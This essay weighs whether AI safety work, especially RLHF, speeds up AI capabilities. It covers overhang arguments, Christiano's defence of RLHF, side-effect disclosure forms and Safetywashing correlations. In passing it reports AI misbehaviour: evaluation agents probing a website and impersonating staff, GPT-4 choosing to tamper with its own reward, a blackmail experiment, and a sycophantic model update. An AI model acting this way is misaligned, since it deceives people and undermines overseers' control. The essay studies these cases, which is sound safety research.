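Altman made the overhang argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly. An early start would leave less unused computing power that could produce a sudden jump in capabilities, and slower improvement would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

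*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives the fullest version of the argument, although its two authors don't entirely accept it. If progress is gradual, researchers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and governments can respond to systems they have already seen. Progress is more likely to be gradual if AGI arrives while computing power is scarce and only a few companies, most of them at least aware of the danger, can build it. And if late months are more valuable than early ones, it can make sense to give up some early months to gain later ones. But as one reader pointed out, nobody can choose gradual progress directly, and a company can only speed up its own work and hope that gradual progress results.

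Money can create an overhang too. One 80,000 Hours respondent thought spending more on large models now could leave companies less room to increase their spending suddenly around the time of AGI. The respondent expected only limited benefit, because some alignment research doesn't need the most capable models and the field is growing anyway.

Conjecture's essay, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, objects that no clear line separates using up an overhang from discovering capabilities sooner. It adds that nobody has a theory of which capabilities are safe in which models, so each new capability is a risk, and the risk grows as models improve. The objection about discovery is correct, but defenders of the overhang argument already admit that AGI would come sooner. Their argument works only if later progress is slow enough to make up for that, which depends on whether the overhang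 is a fixed stock. Putting an idle chip to work leaves one fewer idle chip, but a company that tries a new method may find several more methods and attract the money to buy more chips.

Computing power allows the clearest test. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to chips for AI. By 2026 this slack had largely gone. Demand for AI computing was growing faster than supply, and rental prices for four-year-old chips, which had been falling, were rising.

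Growth in computing capacity has also slowed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that even the richest companies need time to build data centres. All this fits the idea that the industry used up the computing capacity that was easy to get and then had to wait for more.

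But the leading companies have not slowed down much, and three years of heavy spending have not yet led to the gentler growth that proponents of the argument expected. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before.

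Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that other organizations have most of the world's AI computing power, so these companies can also keep growing faster than the total supply by taking a larger share. Funding may limit their growth before supply does. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found in June 2026 that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. After that, the five companies would need to use savings or outside money to keep increasing their spending.

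If computing power does grow more slowly, capabilities probably will too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue that growth in METR's time horizons is proportional to growth in computing power, partly because developers need computing power to find better algorithms. However, their model assumes that AI can't keep improving its own software without more chips, and their experimental evidence is limited.

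That is some support for the overhang argument, but it doesn't justify most capabilities research. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that companies with better algorithms buy more chips because each chip is worth more to them. A better algorithm therefore leads to more hardware in the future as well as better use of existing hardware. Altman's plans had the same problem. In early 2024, a year after warning about unused computing power, he was reportedly trying to raise up to $7 trillion to make more chips.

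The argument applies better to a temporary ban on larger training runs. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the world's total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. Suppose governments froze the size of training runs for a year while chip production kept increasing total capacity at that rate. When the freeze ended, companies could immediately make their runs 2.6 times larger without using a bigger share of the world's chips. Training runs normally take about seven months to grow that much, so a year's freeze would delay them by only about five months and then be followed by a jump. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that this matters only if companies can evade the limit or governments suddenly lift it.

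One researcher dropping a project doesn't cause anything like this. Other projects use the chips, and if another group finds the method later, the jump is only as large as the improvement from that one method.

### When developers can't stop

Knowing more about a model's dangers helps only if its developer can act on that knowledge. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers what happens when countries compete to build AGI first. It borrows a model from Carlsmith in which AI remains safe as long as its capabilities stay below the level that developers know how to handle. Safety researchers can warn that the next system will exceed that level, but a developer afraid of losing the race will ignore the warning. Much of safety research, including tests for dangerous capabilities and audits of a model's goals, consists of such warnings.

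Capable models have helped evaluations more than any other area of safety research, but evaluations are of little use to a company that can't stop development. This is a problem for the claim that safety research needs capable AI. Anthropic's hope that large models will provide convincing evidence of danger partly answers this, since good enough evidence might persuade competitors to stop together.

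Racing also leaves researchers less time with each generation of models, so they have made less progress on safety by the time they reach each level of capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point holds even if alignment research depends entirely on frontier AI. A larger safety workforce could make up for some of the lost time, but a developer in a race has strong reasons to assign its people and AI systems to capabilities work instead.

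Their argument is about nations, and most research projects have no effect on whether nations race. It applies more to a project that makes AI look so profitable or powerful that new competitors join in.

### Choosing between kinds of AI

Capabilities work might also affect which kind of AI becomes transformative first. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that large language models are easier to align than earlier kinds of AI that learned from scratch by playing games. Language models start out knowing a lot about what people want, and they don't begin as agents pursuing their own goals. The second advantage has weakened as companies have turned the models into agents. Epoch AI reported that in October 2026, agents in an outside company's safety evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff.

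*When capabilities work is the safe bet*, an essay from 2026, argues that if language models are still the safer kind of AI, a safety-minded researcher may do more good by making them more capable than by making them safer. Suppose the first superintelligence is equally likely to be a language model or something else, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it is a language model and 90% otherwise. The total risk is then 55%. The table shows how this risk changes if one brilliant researcher can change any one of the other numbers by a tenth.

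| What the researcher works on | Chance that a language model comes first | Risk with a language model | Risk with a rival | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Making language models safer | 50% | 18% | 90% | 54% |
| Making language models more capable | 55% | 20% | 90% | 51.5% |
| Making the rival safer | 50% | 20% | 81% | 50.5% |

The options rank in the same order in the essay's own example. In general, if every number is equally easy to change, making language models more capable is better than making them safer whenever the rival is more than twice as dangerous.

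The essay's figures are not meant to be taken seriously, since the assumption of a tenth is arbitrary. So many people already work on making language models more capable that one more will probably change little, and the rival might be so hard to make safe that any effort on it would be wasted. More capable language models could also help researchers invent the rival sooner. The calculation leaves out time. If making language models more capable made superintelligence arrive early enough to raise both risks by 3.5 percentage points, the total would return to 55%.

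## Did training on human feedback do more good than harm?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best historical test of these arguments. Researchers who worried about an AI catastrophe adapted it to modern AI, hoping it would be a first step towards controlling much more capable systems. OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT, which made AI popular with the public and started a race between Google and Microsoft. Safety researchers still disagree about whether adapting RLHF was a mistake.

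### How the method works

Reinforcement learning rewards a system for good behaviour. It works best when a program can calculate the reward, like the score in a video game, but no program can calculate how helpful an answer is. People can judge that, but a system may need thousands of hours of practice, and paying people to watch all of it would cost too much. RLHF therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgements. For a language model there are three steps:

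1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them.
2. The language model gives several answers to each of many prompts, and people rank them. The reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer.
3. The language model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the language model to earn higher scores.

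If two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). A lead of two points means an 88% chance, and a tie means 50%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the rankings as well as possible.

The scores are only estimates, and training a language model too hard to raise them will produce answers that score well but people dislike. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving too far from the model that step 1 produced. Training maximises *r* − *β* log(*p*/*p*₀), where *p* is the probability the language model now gives to its answer, *p*₀ is the probability the earlier model gave to the same answer, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

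### The founding experiments

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested training on human feedback with simulated robots and Atari games. They hid the real score from the system and asked people to compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips. On eight robot tasks, with 700 comparisons per task, the system did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning that used the real score.

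The Atari results were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the system beat the ordinary method at a driving game but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, even though it was unclear how to write a reward function for one.

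The main achievement was making human feedback cheap. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and a typical Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on human feedback. About 40 contractors wrote answers to roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to roughly 33,000. Raters then preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

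Raters even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. The commercial value was obvious, and a blog post from the time, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, said that even people who cared only about capabilities should be interested.

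The safety results were good but less striking. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but not without that instruction, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. RLHF had made the model better at doing what its user wanted, whether or not that was safe.

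### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano led the 2017 work and left OpenAI in early 2021. He defended the work in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps with help from AI, to evaluate what a model does and train it on those evaluations. He expected simple versions of this to have problems, because people can't easily judge the consequences of complicated actions and a system might behave well until it was able to seize control.

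Christiano wanted researchers to work on these problems, but before 2017 most of those he talked to thought learning from expensive human judgements was impractical. RLHF would remove that objection. It would also provide the tools for more ambitious methods, such as debate between models and amplification, in which AI assistants help a person evaluate work that is too hard to judge alone. He hoped to have a first version of amplification for language models by the end of 2018, and later said his schedule had been about 2.5 times too optimistic.

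He thought the harm was small for several reasons. Imitating good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, so the method added little to companies' income at the time. Others would have developed it as it became more valuable. Safety researchers were also a small share of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. And if they had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly, which is a version of the overhang argument.

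Christiano also disliked slowing AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. The analogy works against someone who wants useless AI for its own sake, but it is weaker against someone who values each extra month before transformative AI and so has a reason to accept the inconvenience.

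Some critics thought RLHF could make AI less safe by removing the visible signs of a problem without fixing its cause. Christiano replied that researchers could still study the problem in models trained without RLHF, and that companies would otherwise hide the signs in cruder ways. He also argued that RLHF made it easier to produce realistic failures for study, for example by training a model with a weak overseer that it could learn to mislead.

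He did not think all RLHF research was good, or that progress on RLHF was automatically progress on alignment. He wanted each project to come with an argument that it helped address an important failure. His examples included getting correct answers to questions that people can't judge, preventing failures too rare to show up in training, and fixing cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers. By that standard, the honesty method would qualify if it stopped a model's answers from concealing information the model has, but not if it only made the answers more pleasing.

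### How much did ChatGPT speed things up?

A critic commenting on Christiano's post thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

Christiano first called this estimate unreasonable, but he and the critic were using different definitions of investment. The critic guessed that the world would spend $200 billion to $500 billion on AI in 2023, including the internal budgets of large companies, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept an increase of that size, which over one year equals one to two and a half weeks of extra spending. He thought it would bring AGI forward by less than a week.

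He estimated that releasing ChatGPT caused one to four weeks of acceleration in total. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending and that there was some chance ChatGPT had made competition much worse. The table shows what each estimate implies if RLHF was responsible for half of the acceleration and a month of acceleration does ten times as much harm as a month of safety research does good. The earlier estimate for safety research as a whole used the same ratio.

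| | Christiano's figure | The critic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration from releasing ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Half of that, for RLHF | 0.5 to 2 weeks | 4 to 8 weeks |
| Safety progress needed to make up for it | 5 to 20 weeks | 40 to 80 weeks |

RLHF plausibly moved safety research forward by a few months, but a year and a half is much harder to believe. All these numbers are guesses, and Christiano did not accept the estimate of one half. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. In his view, a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

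In the InstructGPT experiment, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model about 73% of the time over a GPT-3 model fine-tuned only to imitate people's written answers. RLHF therefore made a noticeable difference, but this comparison probably exaggerates what a company would have lost without it, because the company could have spent the money for rankings on more written answers or on several rounds of corrections.

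John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, discussed that possibility on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024. He thought a developer could have come "pretty close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning by having people edit the model's answers, training it on the edited versions, and repeating this several times. He did not think one round of training on answers written entirely by people would have been enough. Schulman also recalled that Google already had chatbots, though more for fun than practical work, and that ChatGPT's underlying model was already quite good at language and code. His account mostly supports Christiano. RLHF probably made ChatGPT better and easier to build, but OpenAI could have built something similar without it.

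The critic thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became hostile to some users in February 2023, showed the opposite. One commentator had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and the result seemed too unreliable to sell. But others suspected that Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that some older models without RLHF did not. It could also search the web, so users could influence it by planting text online. Because of these other differences, the comparison is weak evidence about RLHF.

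### Would others soon have done it?

Christiano's defence depends heavily on the claim that someone else would soon have developed RLHF. The idea was not new. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues cited about ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, going back to 2011, and said their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two of them. Those two had dealt with small problems, such as systems with only four ways to move. Christiano and colleagues' contribution was to make the approach work at a much larger scale.

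The critic doubted that anyone else was about to do that for language models. Anthropic had also set up RLHF, but many of its staff came from OpenAI, and Schulman had been partly motivated by safety. A team with no such connections setting up RLHF would have been more convincing evidence. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* adds that markets find good ideas quickly only when competition is strong. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier of machine learning and they faced little commercial pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to Christiano might have gone unused for some time.

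That point is fair for the years before 2022 but weaker afterwards. Once any company had a popular chatbot, even one trained by imitation, its competitors would have had strong reasons to try reinforcement learning. The safety researchers' head start was therefore more likely months or a few years than a decade.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have done it anyway, and otherwise did harm by improving capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, as it does in most of science, and that any harm has to be compared with the benefits.

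Suppose capabilities advance 2% faster during the period when the world has RLHF but otherwise wouldn't. Suppose also that each day of acceleration does as much harm as losing ten days of safety research. The next table compares this harm with the benefit if RLHF makes safety research 10% or 30% faster over the same period.

| How much earlier RLHF arrives | Transformative AI arrives sooner by | Equivalent loss of safety research | Gain if safety research is 10% faster | Gain if it is 30% faster |
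|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.6 days | 6 days | 3 days | 9 days |
| 1 year | 7 days | 73 days | 37 days | 110 days |
| 3 years | 22 days | 219 days | 110 days | 329 days |

Developing RLHF early does net harm in every row with the 10% figure and net good in every row with the 30% figure. If others would soon have done the work, both effects are smaller, which reduces the blame and the credit equally but doesn't make a harmful project good.

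The excuse is stronger if some of the benefit lasts after others would have caught up. Christiano thought safety researchers could push companies towards a cleaner, more flexible method instead of a cruder one that gave developers no easy way to change what they rewarded. Suppose this benefit equals 20 days of safety research, however long the head start is. With the 10% figure, a three-year head start still does net harm equal to 89 days of safety research, but a one-month head start now does net good equal to 17 days, so a short head start can be a reason to go ahead.

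Timing can also weaken the case for RLHF. Christiano said the most convincing argument against the value of his work was that most of the methods meant to follow RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3 and only seemed to start working with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on a mid-sized model, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could have worked on something else until larger models arrived. If RLHF became profitable before those methods began to work, then for part of the head start it did harm without providing its main benefit.

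Conjecture's essay also objects that if every alignment researcher reasons that one small acceleration hardly matters, the accelerations add up. The benefits add up too, so this does not by itself show that the work is harmful. But it does show a problem with arguing that others would soon have published the work anyway. Each team can truthfully say that it made little difference, even when the teams together made a large one. Suppose three safety teams could publish a method a month apart, and a company would otherwise discover it two years after the first team. If only the first team holds back, it delays the method by one month, because the second team publishes next. If all three hold back, they delay it by two years.

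This is a good reason for safety researchers to ask who the "others" are. If they are companies with no interest in safety, the researchers can't control their plans. If they are colleagues who would also hold back if asked, the relevant comparison is with a world in which the whole group holds back. Christiano's argument is strongest if companies would have used RLHF within a year or so anyway. The essay's claim that small early gains compound adds little here, since it depends on growth being faster than exponential.

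### What became of RLHF

By 2023, RLHF had become the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models. In the 2024 interview, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel said that the then-current GPT-4 had an Elo rating about 100 points higher than the original. A 100-point lead means that people would prefer the newer version about 64% of the time. Schulman agreed that most of the gain came from training after the initial stage of learning from text. That later training includes more than RLHF, but the gain shows how much companies could benefit from this kind of work.

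Since then, companies have added a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and coding. This training needs no human raters, and it has been important for models that reason at length before they answer. In 2025 and 2026, human preferences still influence how models talk to people, but they are one source of reward among several. Someone estimating the harm of RLHF today should not attribute all recent progress in reinforcement learning to it.

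The method's weaknesses come mostly from human judgements. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a ranking shows only that one answer is better than the alternatives, and all of them may be wrong. Raters also reward habits that models then take too far. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length about simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told raters to reward humility. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much, and partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

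Jan Leike, who worked on both founding papers, told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that "we fundamentally don't think that RLHF will scale". People can't reliably reward the right answer to a question they don't understand, and that problem gets worse as models improve. Christiano had expected this limitation from the start, so it doesn't refute his defence, but it does make much of the safety benefit depend on whether RLHF helped researchers find something better.

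Researchers have done some of that later work. OpenAI combined RLHF with AI assistance to summarise whole books, which are too long for raters to check easily. Constitutional AI replaces some of the human judgements with a model's own. Researchers have also produced the kind of realistic failures Christiano wanted to study. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, he described situations in which GPT-4 would choose to tamper with its own reward, but he called the examples weak. The blackmail experiment of 2025 produced a more striking example.

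RLHF was supposed to lead to a reliable way to oversee models on work that people can't judge, but developers still lack one. RLHF's failures are useful evidence, but researchers could have studied many of them in models trained by other means.

### How far the lesson extends

RLHF probably brought transformative AI forward by days or weeks, and its benefit to safety research may have been as large as that harm or larger. The evidence isn't good enough to say which effect was greater. Safety researchers can speed AI up noticeably without meaning to, but even RLHF, their most famous commercial success, doesn't seem to have saved the industry years.

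RLHF is an atypical safety project. People discuss it because it was so useful to companies, while most safety methods never become part of a product with hundreds of millions of users. Its effect is therefore closer to an upper limit for ordinary projects than to an average. A future method could exceed it, particularly if that method helped AI systems do AI research.

Whether the work was justified also depended on when a researcher joined it. In 2017, Christiano was teaching simulated robots to do backflips, and nobody could have known that the method would help to sell a chatbot. By March 2022, OpenAI had published evidence that users could prefer a small model trained with the method to one a hundred times larger. A researcher who joined then had much more reason to expect a commercial effect and less reason to think that the work would be neglected without them. Similarly, someone could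 be right to start developing the honesty method, and then to stop once companies want it enough to finish it themselves.

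## Can capability side effects be predicted or measured?

If side effects are always as hard to foresee as those of RLHF were in 2017, researchers can't follow the rule of thumb. Two remedies are to ask authors to declare side effects and to measure how closely scores on safety tests correlate with general capability.

### Asking authors to declare side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers who claim to have made AI safer to report both the gain on a safety test, such as how well a model detects unusual inputs, and the change in ordinary performance, such as accuracy at recognising images. More accurate image models are usually better at detecting unusual inputs too, but Hendrycks and Mazeika show that some methods improve detection without much change in accuracy.

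They also wrote a form, the X-Risk Sheet, for authors to attach to their papers. After eight questions about how the work might reduce existential risk, six deal with side effects:

- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
- How might it speed up general capabilities or bring catastrophic risks closer?
- Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on?
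- Does it help with general goals such as efficiency, reasoning, planning or following instructions?
- Does general intelligence or education strongly predict how good people are at the skill?
- Does it improve safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities?

One of several example forms that Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in is for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text games that test whether AI agents behave morally. The Jiminy Cricket team had modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 faster, so that its experiments would run in a reasonable time. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote in the form that this "contributes to general capabilities research". Anyone judging the project by its topic would have missed this contribution. The pair still left the box for general goals unticked, because other tools already gave similar speedups.

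Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) filled out the form for *The Expertise Problem*, a paper on RLHF. They simulated human teachers with different areas of expertise and found that sending each question to the most expert teacher raised a walking robot's average reward from 259 to 890. On the form, they wrote that better reward models could hasten dangerous AI and let people with less expertise train advanced systems. They expected such work to do more good than harm but weren't sure. They thought the answer depended mostly on whether RLHF as a whole was beneficial, which their robot experiments could not show.

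The form in *HarmBench* (2024), a framework for testing whether models refuse harmful requests, says the work should mainly help prevent misuse. It also says the work could backfire, because automated tools for finding failures could make AI more reliable, which would give companies more reason to let it act on its own. *HarmBench* says the safety benefit outweighs this risk for the time being, but does not estimate the size of either.

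These answers are candid and the mechanisms are plausible. But the form doesn't require authors to estimate the size of each effect, so they can admit to a side effect and still reach whatever conclusion they like. One critic compared the form to the ethics questionnaires that psychology students rush through before a deadline, and thought that researchers could claim some remote safety benefit for almost any AI paper. A defender replied that researchers make such claims anyway, in conversation and in grant applications, and that a written answer gives other people something specific to challenge. Written answers help in this way only if reviewers or funders do challenge them.

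The form also covers only what authors choose to publish. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), which tests models by looking for contradictions in their answers, the authors say they removed all ideas about capabilities from the paper. Removing them may have been responsible, but it suggests the project had produced such ideas, and readers can't tell what they were or who else had heard them.

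### Comparing safety tests with general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used measurements instead of authors' judgements. Their title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika were both part of the team, so the study extends their proposal rather than testing it independently. It had three steps:

1. The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread.
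2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of test scores on which the models differed most. If *B* is the table of scores, with one row per model, and *w* is the list of weights, the models' capability scores are *Bw*. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the order is the same, 0% if the rankings are unrelated, and negative if more capable models tend to be less safe.

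For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of about 82%. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
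| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally when making decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| Biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

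Scores on about half the safety tests examined correlated strongly with general capability. A company could therefore improve its results on these tests by training a larger model and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety.

A test's topic was a poor guide to how its scores correlated with capabilities. Some questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, give too little information to answer, while others give enough. The correlation was −37% for the first set and 77% for the second. BBQ included the second set only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as a measure of safety.

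Two measures of calibration can differ widely in how strongly they correlate with accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika had advised safety researchers to work on calibration instead of accuracy. But the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 96% correlation with accuracy, while the calibration error had only a 20% correlation. If a model claims confidence *c* and is right a fraction *p* of the time, its Brier score is (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), and lower is better. A model that claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24. One that claims 90% and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets the better score. The calibration error avoids this problem because it uses only the first term.

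### What a correlation can't show

A high correlation means that more capable models do better on a safety test, but it doesn't show that work on the test makes models more capable.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, developed something close to the honesty method. They found patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthened them. This raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18 percentage points. The method changed how an existing model used what it had already learned, so the higher score does not necessarily mean the model became more capable, even though TruthfulQA scores closely follow capability. Comparing the model's results on general tests before and after the change, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, would help show whether it did.

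The same problem affects the harshest judgement in *Safetywashing*, that much of the research on scalable oversight (supervising models that know more than their supervisors) repackages capabilities research. The paper bases this on correlations of 78% and 89% between the field's usual tests and capability. But researchers can also use hard questions to test whether a weak judge can get the truth out of a stronger model. The relevant result is then how much the method helps the judge, which a comparison across models can't measure.

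Ren and colleagues reply that researchers don't stick to careful comparisons for long. Early work on robustness to corrupted images used measures that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them. This shift is a good reason to distrust a popular safety score, but not to conclude that a particular project had a large side effect.

The sample is also small. Even with 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 30% would be consistent with a true value from about −10% to 60%, and models from the same company aren't really independent. The very high and very low figures in the table are fairly reliable, but the true values for the middle ones could easily be above or below 40%. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues think some robustness tests once measured something distinct from capability and later came to correlate with it, so the figures may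 have changed since.

*The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a summary of the study, advises researchers to work on problems that making models larger won't solve. This is sensible advice for finding safety gains that will last, but it is less useful for avoiding acceleration, because a project can make a model much easier to sell without changing its capability score.

### Does understanding models help people improve them?

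People have argued at length about the capability side effects of interpretability research. Their main example begins with Anthropic's research on induction heads, parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the same text will follow again. In December 2022, another group published H3, an architecture that mostly replaces attention, the mechanism by which a model compares each word with the others. For a text of *n* words, attention requires computing proportional to *n*², while H3's replacement requires computing proportional to *n* log *n*. If the text becomes ten times as long, attention needs 100 times as much computing, while the replacement needs not much more than ten times as much.

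According to *Interpretability externalities case study*, the researchers behind H3 and its successor, Hyena, said that the work on induction heads had inspired them. One commenter knew of other papers that credited interpretability for an improvement, but said that none had contributed to the best models and that the gains tended to disappear as models grew.

That reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Mamba, a later architecture, built on H3, and companies including Nvidia have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. So interpretability contributed something to a design that companies use. How much is unclear, because H3 belonged to a line of research already under way, and H3's designers might have found the same improvements without knowing about induction heads.

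Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, also found very few capability gains from interpretability. Most progress in AI had come from broad insights and trial and error, not from a detailed understanding of what happens inside models. But they were not very reassured, because they expected better tools to give everyone more insight, so the risk would grow in proportion to the benefit. Interpretability may have had few side effects only because it didn't yet work well.

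The researchers they consulted disagreed about what to do. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, agreed that the field had done little for either safety or capabilities. He thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone improve models, but would be paralysed if they tried to trace every indirect effect. Another researcher thought that alignment might require enough understanding to write a model as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that this understanding would probably lead to massive capability gains. Stephen Casper pointed out that many techniques for making models easier to interpret make them perform worse.

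Estimates of capability side effects also depend heavily on what counts as interpretability. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts includes informal studies of attention, such as work on "attention sinks" (words that attract a model's attention regardless of their meaning), and says these studies have led to numerous fundamental improvements. He cites the improvements to defend the field against the charge that it is useless, but a follower of the rule of thumb would count them as harm.

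One commenter on the H3 case argued that any general insight will help capabilities more than safety, because capabilities research is easier and employs more people. Another replied that this doesn't follow, because people already have several ways to solve an easy problem and one more adds little, while the first workable approach to a hard problem may be extremely valuable. The reply is correct, though it doesn't show which effect is larger.

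The first commenter recommended studying something specific to safety, such as a model's values, instead of how models work in general. Researchers could then predict roughly what their results would be useful for, but they might miss dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

### Robustness and flaw detection

Hendrycks and Mazeika's sample forms suggest that work on robustness and hidden flaws has small side effects. One form covers a method for making image models resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool them. The method made the models less accurate on normal images and much more expensive to train, so most companies didn't use it. This is good evidence that it did little to speed up AI.

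The usual reply is that anything that makes a product more usable has side effects. *Safetywashing* lists a version of this argument, that poor robustness keeps self-driving cars from wider use. Even in their form for research on trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model), Hendrycks and Mazeika write that reliable detection could lead armed forces to trust AI more and use it in weapons.

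The two sides are mostly talking about different channels. A robustness method may teach other researchers nothing about building better models but still bring in money. The honesty method would probably bring in a lot, and a test for rare trojans very little, because few companies would buy it. Researchers can often predict this by asking whether companies would pay for the result, which is likely to be a better guide than the name of the field.

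### When a safety test shows people what to build

An evaluation can show other people how to get more out of a model, even though it doesn't change the model itself. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, outside evaluators tested whether it could gather resources and spread by putting it in a loop in which it could run code, make plans and delegate work to copies of itself. OpenAI described the test in its report on the model. About two weeks later, a developer released AutoGPT, a program that ran GPT-4 in a similar loop, and some people have claimed that the safety test inspired it.

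AutoGPT's timing and its resemblance to the test make it possible that the test influenced it, but don't show that it did. In 2022, researchers had already published a method that alternates reasoning with actions, and other hobbyists were building similar programs in the same weeks as AutoGPT. Even if the test did have an influence, it probably brought AutoGPT forward by only days or weeks.

A test can also become a target for training. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments in AI research. The model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the result to design the next one, with up to 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip. The study compares models with the best human attempt on eight tasks, using 24 human experts in total and at least two for each task. A model that reaches the same result with half the computing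 has a multiplier of 2.

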